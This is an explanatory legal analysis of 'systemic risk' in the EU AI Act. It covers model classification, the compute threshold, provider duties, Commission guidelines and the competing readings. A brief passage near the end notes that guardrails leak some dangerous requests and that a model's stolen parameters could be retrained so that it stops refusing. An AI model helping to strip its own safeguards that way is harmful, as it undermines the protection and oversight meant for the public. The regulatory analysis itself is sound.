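# Classifying a model and assessing its risks: the two uses of "systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

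## One term with two jobs in the AI Act

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply in stages. Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V deals with the large models that underlie many of those products, and it uses the phrase "systemic risk" in two ways. In Articles 51 and 52 the phrase is part of the name of a category, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", while in Article 55 it means the dangers that the developers of those models must assess and reduce.

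In its plain-language summary of the rules, the European Commission uses the term both ways in one sentence. It says that providers of the most advanced or most impactful models, "namely those presenting systemic risks", have extra obligations "to assess and mitigate these systemic risks". A model can enter this group based on a figure for computing power, before anyone has tested it for dangers. But a literal reader would conclude that a company has to know its model's dangers before the duty to look for them begins. It helps to call the group of models the *systemic-risk class* and keep *systemic risk* for the danger alone.

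### The models, the companies and the regulator

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. The definition in Article 3(63), on the *Article 3* page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release on the market. Under Article 3(3), a provider is whoever develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model.

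The Commission is the EU's executive body, and its AI Office supervises these providers. Under Article 3(47), the Act's references to the AI Office are legally references to the Commission. National authorities supervise many other AI products, but the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, as the European Parliament and Council restated in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. A scientific panel of 60 independent AI experts supports the AI Office's enforcement work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The panel can also alert the Commission to a model that belongs in the class.

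### What the definitions cover

Article 3(2) defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. An unlikely catastrophe can therefore count as much as a likely but moderate injury.

Under Article 3(64), a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it is at least as capable as the best general-purpose models on record. The definition lists no skills and sets no fixed score, so the level a new model has to reach rises as the leading models improve. It also doesn't mention harm, so under its wording a model could have high-impact capabilities and be harmless.

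The definition of "systemic risk", in Article 3(65), is longer. A danger counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of reach or because of harm, which has already happened or which one could reasonably foresee, to fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society at large.
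- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the provider of a model through the companies that build on it to the people who use their products.

A model does not pose a systemic risk merely by being popular, because a systemic risk is still a risk, and under Article 3(2) a risk requires some prospect of harm. The "or" in the middle condition might seem to let wide reach suffice without any harm, but that reading is hard to reconcile with this definition.

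The definition of systemic risk relies on the definition of high-impact capabilities, which does not itself refer to risk. Article 3 defines dozens of terms but not "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and Article 51 determines which models belong to that class. Rival readings of the Act differ on whether having the most advanced capabilities is enough for a model to count as dangerous under the law.

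### Two questions, two procedures

Article 51(1), whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, sets out two ways for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate technical tools such as indicators and benchmarks. It also qualifies if the Commission designates it by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII.

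Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a one followed by 25 zeros. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Each floating-point operation is a single step, such as one multiplication, on numbers of the kind computers use for decimals.

Article 51(3) lets the Commission change this threshold when better algorithms or hardware mean that it no longer reflects the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not take effect if the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, objects within three months.

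The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risks. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the class and keeps it up to date.

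Article 55(1) covers which risks the model poses and how its provider can reduce them. This work follows a different timetable from classification. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* pairs the article with the matching recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. Under recital 114, providers should evaluate a model, above all before first placing it on the market, and should continue to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout its lifecycle.

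Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company knows from the plan that the model will pass the threshold, so the two weeks can start before the model is finished. The company can therefore know the model's class long before anyone can test what the model can do, such as whether it would help an intruder break into a hospital's network.

| | Is the model in the systemic-risk class? (Articles 51 and 52) | Which systemic risks does it pose, and how can the provider reduce them? (Article 55(1)) |
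|---|---|---|
| **Who answers** | The provider notifies; the Commission rules on any objection and can designate models itself | The provider, under the supervision of the AI Office |
| **When** | Within two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will; no deadline for designation | Evaluation above all before the first release on the EU market, then continuous assessment |
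| **On what evidence** | Training compute, benchmarks and other indicators; for designation, the Annex XIII criteria | Model evaluations, adversarial tests, the sources of each risk, monitoring after release |
| **With what legal effect** | The model joins the class and the public list, and its provider takes on the duties in Article 55(1) | The provider must mitigate the risks; if it fails to, the Commission can order corrections and impose fines |

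A provider that tests its model thoroughly and finds little danger has done part of what Article 55 requires, but that article does not allow the model to leave the systemic-risk class because of the finding. The provider would have to make that argument under Article 52.

Whether the term is singular or plural partly indicates which meaning the drafters intended. They mostly wrote "with systemic risk" for the class of models and "systemic risks" for the dangers. Article 52(2) contains both forms and follows this distinction. But a sentence in Article 55(2) uses the plural in the name of the class, so it would be rash to base an interpretation on the singular or plural form alone.

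### The four duties that classification triggers

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties. It has to document certain information for authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports from the Commission's announcement. Providers of models in the systemic-risk class have four more. In the wording that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page reproduces, they must:

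- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail or misbehave), so as to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether these stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
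- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, and to national authorities as appropriate, without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Evaluation and mitigation both depend on systemic risk in the sense of a danger, because a provider has to know what it is looking for. The wording on incidents and cybersecurity is less tied to that idea. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, and the death of one person is enough to meet the definition. That is a far lower bar than harm that spreads across the value chain. Recital 115, on cybersecurity, covers accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft of the model. A provider whose risk assessment found nothing alarming would still have to report incidents and secure its servers, which is one practical reason why classification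 matters in its own right.

### The Guidelines, the Code and the Court

Two documents from July 2025 add detail on different matters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, explain which models the duties cover and which companies count as providers. Under the Guidelines, a model generally qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to a summary by the digital-policy project CADE, *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. That threshold is a hundred times lower than the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the systemic-risk class. It also has weaker legal standing, because it is the Commission's own rule of thumb, while the higher threshold is written into the Act itself.

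The Guidelines do not bind anyone outside the Commission. They still matter because the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation they contain, as the law firm Freshfields points out in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes what a provider can do to meet its duties, and its Safety and Security chapter covers those in Article 55. Independent experts submitted the Code to the Commission on 10 July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories; X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

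Signing a code of practice carries less legal weight than following a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that follows such a standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities start by assuming that it complies, so far as the standard covers the duty. The European Parliament and Council state in recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus that a code carries no such presumption. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard has to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

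Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so neither the Guidelines nor the Code can settle what "systemic risk" means in it. In practice, providers face the Commission's interpretation, but a provider that loses a dispute with the Commission can take it to the Court.

### The timetable, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties took effect a year before the penalties. Under Article 113, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces from the consolidated text, Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, but Article 101, which covers fines for model providers, did not apply until the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. On that day the Commission gained the power to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block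 market access*, reports that the fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million and that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

The AI Office used its new powers within the month, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Publishing these summaries is a basic duty that applies whether or not a model is in the systemic-risk class.

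The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) refers to special rules in Article 111(3) for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of models released after the duties began get no such grace period.

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the rules on high-risk AI systems but did not change these dates. It also kept almost all of the law on general-purpose models. Articles 51 and 52 and the definitions of risk, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk are unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Legislators replaced only one paragraph in Articles 51 to 56, Article 56(6), which had allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice by an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers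 the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its view of the code's adequacy. Legislators did not update Article 55(2) to match, and it still refers to an "approved" code of practice. Recital 41 supports the sensible reading that providers may rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

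## The Commission's view: advanced capabilities are enough

The European Commission reads the Act as placing a model in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, even if nobody has identified a particular danger. The fullest account of this reading is in paragraphs 25 to 42 of the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

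### The argument in steps

Those paragraphs follow the order of the procedure, so the reasoning is scattered among them. Put in logical order, it runs like this:

1. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A model without such capabilities therefore does not present one (paragraph 34).
2. A model that does have them typically presents systemic risks, though there may be exceptions (paragraph 33).
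3. High-impact capabilities are enough to put a model in the class, and its provider takes on the extra duties from that moment (paragraphs 26 and 27).
4. Training compute is a relevant measure for identifying such capabilities, so the Act presumes that a model has them once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP (paragraph 28).
5. A provider that thinks the presumption is wrong about its own model has to produce the evidence (paragraphs 34 and 37).
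6. Which systemic risks the model poses, and how to reduce them, are matters for Article 55. Safeguards count there and have no bearing on membership of the class (paragraph 40).

Article 3(65) defines systemic risks as "specific to" high-impact capabilities. This supports the conclusion that a model without those capabilities has no systemic risks, but it does not show that a model with them has any. Altitude sickness is specific to high altitude, yet many people who climb high never get it. The Commission relies on the word "typically" to conclude that models with high-impact capabilities have systemic risks, and it cites no evidence for this in the Guidelines.

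Recital 111 fills much of this gap. The text on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page starts from the premise that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities" and concludes that a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities". The phrase "should be considered" shows that legislators wanted regulators to treat a frontier model as if it were dangerous, without claiming that every such model is.

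A recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it. Here the recital and Article 51(1)(a) support the same reading, since the article requires only that a model have high-impact capabilities and contains no separate test of risk. The European Commission follows the same logic in its answers to frequently asked questions, where it describes models above the compute threshold as "classified as presenting systemic risks", although Article 51(2) presumes only that they have high-impact capabilities.

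However, Recital 111 only partly supports the Commission's view. Legislators also wrote there that thresholds and benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, its capabilities and its "associated systemic risk". So they expected the measure of capability to predict how dangerous a model is, and a threshold that stopped doing so would need revision.

### Why look at capability before risk?

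The best practical reason for the Commission's reading, which the Guidelines do not spell out, is that Article 55 requires providers to look for systemic risks. If a model entered the class only after someone had found such a risk, this duty would apply only to providers whose models someone had already examined. A company that tested too little to find a risk would stay outside the class.

Timing also supports this view. Legislators acknowledged in recital 111 that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better only after its release, or once the businesses that deploy it start working with it. A regulator that waited for this evidence would be classifying models already in use.

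The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. If the class includes a harmless model, the provider pays for unnecessary tests and paperwork but can ask the Commission to remove the model from the class. A dangerous model outside the class reaches the market without the extra evaluation, incident reporting and security that the Act requires for models in it.

A company can work out a model's training compute before it has a model to test. The European Commission's explanation of the lower threshold for general-purpose models notes that training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number, which providers can estimate fairly easily, but calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's in-house science service, ran a pool of outside experts on these questions from September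 2024 to June 2025. Their work informed the Guidelines, and one of their six reports is about compute thresholds.

The threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, but the level of high-impact capabilities moves with the frontier, as paragraph 38 of the Guidelines confirms. As training budgets grow, more companies will cross the threshold with models that are far from the frontier. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold, which dated from 2023, in the coming months. Each provider would have to notify the Commission and, if it thought its model was wrongly classified, prove it. This makes the presumption a worse guide to capability, though it doesn't refute the idea that capability should decide the classification.

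The compute threshold can also miss a model. Suppose a company trains more efficiently and matches the leading models with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under Article 51(1)(a), its model has high-impact capabilities and belongs in the class. However, in two footnotes the European Commission treats the compute threshold and a separate rule for modified models as the only triggers for notification until a delegated act adds others. But Article 52(1) requires notification of any model that meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), so a cautious provider would notify anyway.

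### Estimating compute and notifying the Commission

The procedure begins before training. Legislators reasoned in recital 112, which the European Commission quotes, that providers can know early whether a model will pass the threshold because they allocate computing resources in advance. The Commission therefore concludes that providers should make their estimate before they start the large pre-training run, the main run that builds a model's general capabilities from a large amount of data.

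Under recital 111, the estimate has to include that run and all other computation meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment. This includes generating synthetic data (artificial examples for the model to learn from) and fine-tuning (further training to adapt or specialise the model).

If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period begins. If it is below, the provider should still monitor its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's lifecycle. A company that planned to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP but later decided to add 2 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning before release would reach 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and have to notify.

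The notification can be short. The provider gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and describes how it arrived at the number, including any approximations it made where it lacked precise information. At this stage the Commission does not ask for a list of the model's risks.

### Contesting the classification

A provider that contests its model's classification under Article 52(2) has to rely on the model's "specific characteristics". The Commission allows it to argue either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that the model has them but presents no systemic risks.

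Most of the Commission's guidance is about a provider's claim that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. This claim fits the Commission's theory, under which a model without those capabilities has no systemic risks. It fits the wording of Article 52(2) less well, because that paragraph is about a model that "meets the condition" in Article 51(1)(a), which is having high-impact capabilities. On a literal reading, a provider whose model lacked them would have nothing to contest under Article 52(2). The Commission therefore lets a provider use the procedure when the Act merely presumes that its model has them. That is sensible, since a presumption that nobody could rebut would work as a fixed rule.

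The provider bears the burden of proof. According to the European Commission, it should submit what it knows at the time about the model's actual or expected capabilities, including benchmark results or forecasts of them. The Commission also strongly advises providers to add anything else that may affect capabilities:

- the model's architecture and number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets);
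- the number of training examples, and how the provider selected and processed the data;
- the training techniques;
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles;
- the tools it should be able to use and the length of text it should be able to take in at once.

The Commission then considers whether the provider has presented sufficiently substantiated arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The Guidelines do not define "manifestly", but the word suggests that raising some doubt is not enough. Article 52 does not use the word and sets the standard as "sufficiently substantiated arguments", so a provider could argue before the Court of Justice that the Commission had set a higher bar than the legislators did.

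Before it rejects a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file, subject to confidentiality. The Commission must give reasons for its decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Neither Article 52 nor this part of the Guidelines sets a deadline for the decision.

The lack of a deadline matters because the provider's duties continue while it contests the classification. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the Article 55 duties have applied since the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a). If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model loses its classification, but the duties end only when the Commission informs the provider.

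After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the decision was based on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then change the acceptance to a rejection. It can also designate the model later under the Annex XIII criteria.

The other argument, that a highly capable model presents no systemic risks, gets far less attention. The Commission accepts in paragraph 33 of the Guidelines that such models may exist. It says providers cannot rely on their safeguards to make this argument, but gives no example of grounds that would succeed. The law firm Freshfields, in its summary of the Guidelines, mentions only the argument that a model lacks high-impact capabilities. But the text of Article 52(2) includes the other argument, and those who hold that the model itself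 must present a systemic risk build much of their case on it. The Commission therefore treats advanced capabilities as enough for a model to enter the class, with a narrow exception for a capable model that presents no systemic risks.

### An example with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Imagine a company that plans a language model with 400 billion parameters and wants to train it on 9.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six floating-point operations per parameter per token:

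6 × (4 × 10^11) × (9.6 × 10^12) ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is 2.3 times the threshold. The company has two weeks to notify the Commission, and it decides to contest the classification at the same time.

The company's evidence is a scaling analysis. It has trained a series of small models with the same methods, plotted their benchmark scores against the compute they used, and extended the curve to the size of the planned model. The forecast might be a score of 60% on a demanding set of problems, while the best model already on the market scores 75%. The company also gives details of its architecture and data to show that it uses no unusual technique that would lift the model above the curve.

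Under paragraph 39, the Commission would first consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold and how well its compute indicates that it is among the most advanced models. A total of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP is weaker evidence of that if many ordinary models have used as much. The Commission would then consider the forecast gap of 15 points, which looks substantial, although the Guidelines don't set a margin that would be sufficient. A model that trails on one benchmark may also lead on another, so the company would do well to submit forecasts for several kinds of task, such as programming and science.

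The Commission assesses whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", which may be many months before release. Suppose the company instead forecasts a score of 78% and expects its rivals to reach 90% by the time its model comes out. The model would trail the frontier at release, but its expected score is higher than that of any model available when the company notifies. On the most natural reading of paragraph 39, the company would lose the argument that its model trails the frontier.

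A training run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP passes the threshold when it is about 43% complete. If training lasts 100 days at a steady pace, that happens on day 44, which seems the most natural date for the Article 55 duties to begin. If the Commission decides on the company's arguments on day 70, the company will have been under those duties for almost four weeks while it waited, and the duties will continue if the Commission rejects the arguments.

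If the Commission accepts a company's argument, the company must still check its model's results and notify the Commission again if the facts behind the acceptance change substantially, as they would if the finished model scored 77% where the forecast was 60%.

### Safeguards do not take a model out of the class

Suppose a second company expects its model to match the frontier but argues that the model is safe because it will refuse dangerous requests and a filter will catch any it doesn't refuse. In paragraph 40, the European Commission rejects this kind of argument, whether the safeguards are already built or only planned. In its view, the model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The refusals and the filter can count towards the mitigation that Article 55(1) requires.

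Letting good safeguards take a model out of the systemic-risk class would be self-defeating, because it would also release the provider from its Article 55 duty to maintain those safeguards and check that they still work. The provider could then weaken them, and the duty to mitigate would not apply again until the Commission brought the model back into the class.

The line between a safeguard and one of the model's "specific characteristics" is harder to draw. A filter that runs alongside a model is clearly a safeguard. But a provider might also remove texts about dangerous viruses from the training data, so that the model never learns much about them. The Commission lists data curation among the facts that may bear on a model's capabilities, which suggests that a provider could cite this choice as evidence that its model falls short of the frontier. But a model with a gap in virology could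 still match the best models at nearly everything else. Its provider would then have to argue that the model presents no systemic risks despite its high-impact capabilities, and the Guidelines do not settle whether the Commission would treat the same choice of data as a mitigation and disregard it.

### Designation, and when the duties begin

The Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision. It can do so on two grounds, which have different consequences for the provider.

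Under Article 52(4), the Commission may designate a model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII. It can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel. The provider may have had no reason to expect this, and its duties begin only when the Commission informs it. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but under Article 52(5) it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission upholds its decision, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

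Designation under Article 52(1) applies when a provider should have notified the Commission but did not. The duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and the Commission may also fine the provider. The right to request a reassessment under Article 52(5) covers only designations under Article 52(4). A provider that did not notify may also have lost its chance to contest the classification, because Article 52(2) requires it to submit its arguments with the notification.

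The difference can amount to months of liability. Suppose a model passes 10^25 FLOP on 1 March, its provider does not tell the Commission, and the Commission designates it on 1 September. The provider has been in breach of any Article 55 duty it neglected during those six months. If the Commission had instead designated a smaller model that day because of its impact, that model's provider would have no earlier breaches, because its Article 55 duties would have begun only on designation.

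The Commission's account of designation under Article 52(1) also shows how far it equates capability with risk. Article 52(1), as it appears on the European Commission's page, lets the Commission designate an unnotified model "presenting systemic risks". In paragraph 45 of the Guidelines, the Commission describes the same power as covering an unnotified model that meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is a test of capability. Either the two phrases mean the same thing, and the Commission can use this power without identifying a danger, or they differ, and the Commission has dropped a requirement that the legislators wrote into the Act.

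### What the Commission had published by late 2026

The Commission has been able to designate models and rule on providers' arguments since 2 August 2025. Under paragraph 115 of the Guidelines, it expected any provider that was then training or planning a model in the systemic-risk class to notify it within two weeks, by 16 August 2025.

By late November 2026, the Commission's pages about Articles 51 and 52 still showed no list of models in the class, no designation, no decision on a provider's arguments against classification and no delegated act changing the threshold. This does not prove that none exists, because formal acts appear in the EU's Official Journal and Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on providers' arguments. The Commission must publish the list, but Article 52(6) sets no deadline and allows it to protect trade secrets and other confidential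 information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from these pages which models have entered the class, or whether any provider has tried to get one out.

The European Commission's page for Article 51 still listed the threshold as 10^25 FLOP on 23 November 2026. The page's text dates from 27 July, so it would not reflect a change adopted in the autumn.

A European Commission question-and-answer page online in March 2025 had already raised the possibility of adjusting the threshold or adding others. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief national governments on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold, to spare their companies some of the regulatory burden. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported a revision along with a rebuttal mechanism.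 Bertuzzi later reported that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to an update.

Raising the threshold would be consistent with the Commission's view. If capability determines which models belong in the class, a threshold closer to the actual frontier would identify them more accurately, and fewer providers would have to prove that their models lack advanced capabilities. But capable models below the new threshold would not be presumed to belong in the class, so the Commission would have to rely more on designating models individually.

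The scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to a designation, held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Enforcement began in August with the AI Office's requests for information. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These questions resemble the duties in Article 55, which apply only to providers of models in the class. The Commission may well already be treating some models as part of the class, without having published a list of them.

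## The view that the model itself must present a systemic risk

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that high-impact capabilities are "necessary but not sufficient" for classifying a model as one with systemic risk. In their view, the model must also present a danger that meets the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). A version of their paper appeared in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

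### The argument from near-perfect guardrails

Hacker and colleagues concede that Article 51(1) seems at first glance to make capabilities sufficient for classification. They reject that reading because it would include every model among the most advanced, even one that could not cause systemic harm. Their example is a model with "near-perfect guardrails", meaning safeguards that stop almost all dangerous uses.

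Supporters of this view also cite the definition of systemic risk, which requires more than that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities: that is only one of three conditions. A model can match the best models on mathematics or programming tests without anyone having shown that it poses a systemic risk.

Other researchers also accept that a highly capable model may not be dangerous. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, writes that some models above the training-compute threshold may pose no systemic risk. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, observes that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk. Both points are about models, however, and a legal reading of Article 51(1) needs support in the Act.

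### The support in Article 52

The best support for this view is Article 52(2), which lets a provider whose model meets the capability condition demonstrate that "although it meets that requirement", the model presents no systemic risks and "therefore should not be classified" as a member of the class. The word "therefore" makes the absence of systemic risks a reason to keep a capable model out of the class, which it could not be if capabilities always determined the classification.

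Recital 112, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also ties classification to whether the model itself presents systemic risks. Under the recital, a provider should be able to show that its model exceptionally presents no such risks and "thus should not be classified" as a model with systemic risk.

Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject a provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has failed to demonstrate that its model presents no systemic risks. The paragraph does not mention capabilities, so the provider has to prove that the model is not dangerous.

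Three other paragraphs of Article 52 refer to models that present systemic risks. Article 52(1) lets the Commission designate an unnotified model "presenting systemic risks", although the Commission treats this phrase as a test of capability in its Guidelines. Article 52(4) lets it designate a model "as presenting systemic risks", and under Article 52(5) it may reassess whether a designated model "can still be considered to present systemic risks". Read alone, these phrases suggest the Commission has to find a danger.

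But Article 52(4) and (5) both tie whether a model presents systemic risks to Annex XIII. According to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* page, the annex is for determining whether a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in Article 51(1)(a). Its first three criteria are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of training compute, none of which measures harm. In Article 52(4) and (5), "presenting systemic risks" may therefore mean little more than that a model belongs to the class, and the textual case for this view rests mainly on Article 52(2) and (3).

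### The case for the Commission's reading

Under Article 51(1), as the European Commission publishes it, a model "shall be classified" as one with systemic risk if it meets "any of the following conditions". High-impact capabilities are one of the two conditions. Hacker and colleagues in effect add a requirement to that condition. The legislators could easily have included that requirement if they had wanted it.

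The claim that high-impact capabilities are "necessary" also conflicts with Article 51(1)(b), which lets the Commission designate a model because its *impact* is equivalent, even if the model does not match the frontier. The Commission acknowledged in its FAQ that some less advanced models may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software that developers build around a model). That is hard to reconcile with its reasoning in the Guidelines that a model without high-impact capabilities presents no systemic risks.

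Recital 111 supports the Commission's reading more strongly. If regulators should consider every model with high-impact capabilities to present systemic risks, then such a model meets the definition in Article 3(65) by assumption, and nobody has to establish the danger separately. However, the text that the European Commission publishes also describes the compute threshold as creating a presumption that a model belongs in the class, which goes further than Article 51(2). A provider can try to rebut a presumption of membership, which fits well with Article 52(2).

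Several commentators assume that a model's capabilities are enough for it to pose a systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) summarises Article 51(1) as a rule on when a model "poses a systemic risk". *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) contrasts the Act's high-risk category, which depends on how people use a system, with systemic risk, which it ties to capabilities that could have widespread effects before any specific deployment.

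*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) starts from the same link between capabilities and the class. The proposed method runs a model on benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics and programming, combines the results into one weighted score and compares it with a reference model's score. The score does not measure harm. If capabilities are enough, such a score could decide the classification, although Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren leave open whether their method is suitable for that purpose. None of these three works settles the dispute, because stating the general rule does little to establish how wide the exception is.

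Articles 51 and 52 fit together best as a rule and an exception. High-impact capabilities put a model in the class, and its provider can have it removed by proving that it presents no systemic risks. A law on dangerous dogs could work the same way, by registering every dog of certain breeds unless the owner proves that the animal is harmless. Such a law would exist because some dogs are dangerous, but a dog's breed would be enough to register it. Hacker and colleagues are right that a capable model without systemic risks does not belong in the class, but Article 51(1) does not require proof of risk to put a model there.

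### What the disagreement changes

On either reading, the provider bears the burden of proof. Under Article 52(3), a model counts as part of the class if its provider cannot demonstrate that it presents no systemic risks. The Commission does not have to prove that the model is dangerous, and the provider cannot rely on the fact that nobody has looked for such risks. The dispute is about which arguments can meet the provider's burden.

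| A model with high-impact capabilities | The Commission's reading | The reading of Hacker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has assessed its dangers | In the class | In the class, because the provider has the burden of proof |
| Its provider proves that it lacks any dangerous ability | Can leave the class | Does not belong in the class |
| It has dangerous abilities, but near-perfect guardrails block them | In the class | Does not belong in the class |

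The readings may also differ on the period before the Commission decides. The Commission holds that the duties in Article 55 continue until it tells the provider that it accepts the arguments. But if a model must present a systemic risk to belong in the class, a model that presents none was never in it, and its provider never had those duties. The wording of Article 52(2) offers some support for this, since it refers to a model that "should not be classified", while paragraph 42 of the Commission's Guidelines refers to a model that is "no longer classified".

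Suppose a model passes the compute threshold in March, its provider does no adversarial testing, and the Commission accepts in September that the model presents no systemic risks. On the Commission's reading, the provider neglected a duty for six months, but it did nothing wrong if the duty applies only to models that themselves present a systemic risk.

### Why guardrails are a weak example

In paragraph 40 of the Guidelines, the Commission refuses to let safeguards take a model out of the class. This would rule out the guardrails example, but not the idea that risk matters to classification, because someone can believe that a harmless model should stay out of the class and judge whether it is harmless without counting its safeguards.

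The disagreement is about whether "risk" means the danger before safeguards or the danger that remains after them. Risk managers call these inherent risk and residual risk. Article 3(2) defines risk by probability and severity but does not specify whether it means inherent or residual risk. However, Article 55(1) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and that wording makes more sense if the risk exists before it is mitigated, which favours the Commission on this point.

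Near-perfect guardrails may also leave a serious danger. Guardrails that block 99.9% of a million dangerous requests would still let 1,000 through, and even one could be too many if it helps someone make a biological weapon. Anyone who obtains a copy of the model's parameters may also be able to retrain it so that it stops refusing.

The view is also hard to apply in practice. A provider has to present its arguments with its notification, which may be due before training starts, when its guardrails are only planned and cannot be tested. If tests a year later show little danger, the provider has no right to a new decision under Article 52, because reassessment is only for models designated under Article 52(4).

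### Which "specific characteristics" could still count?

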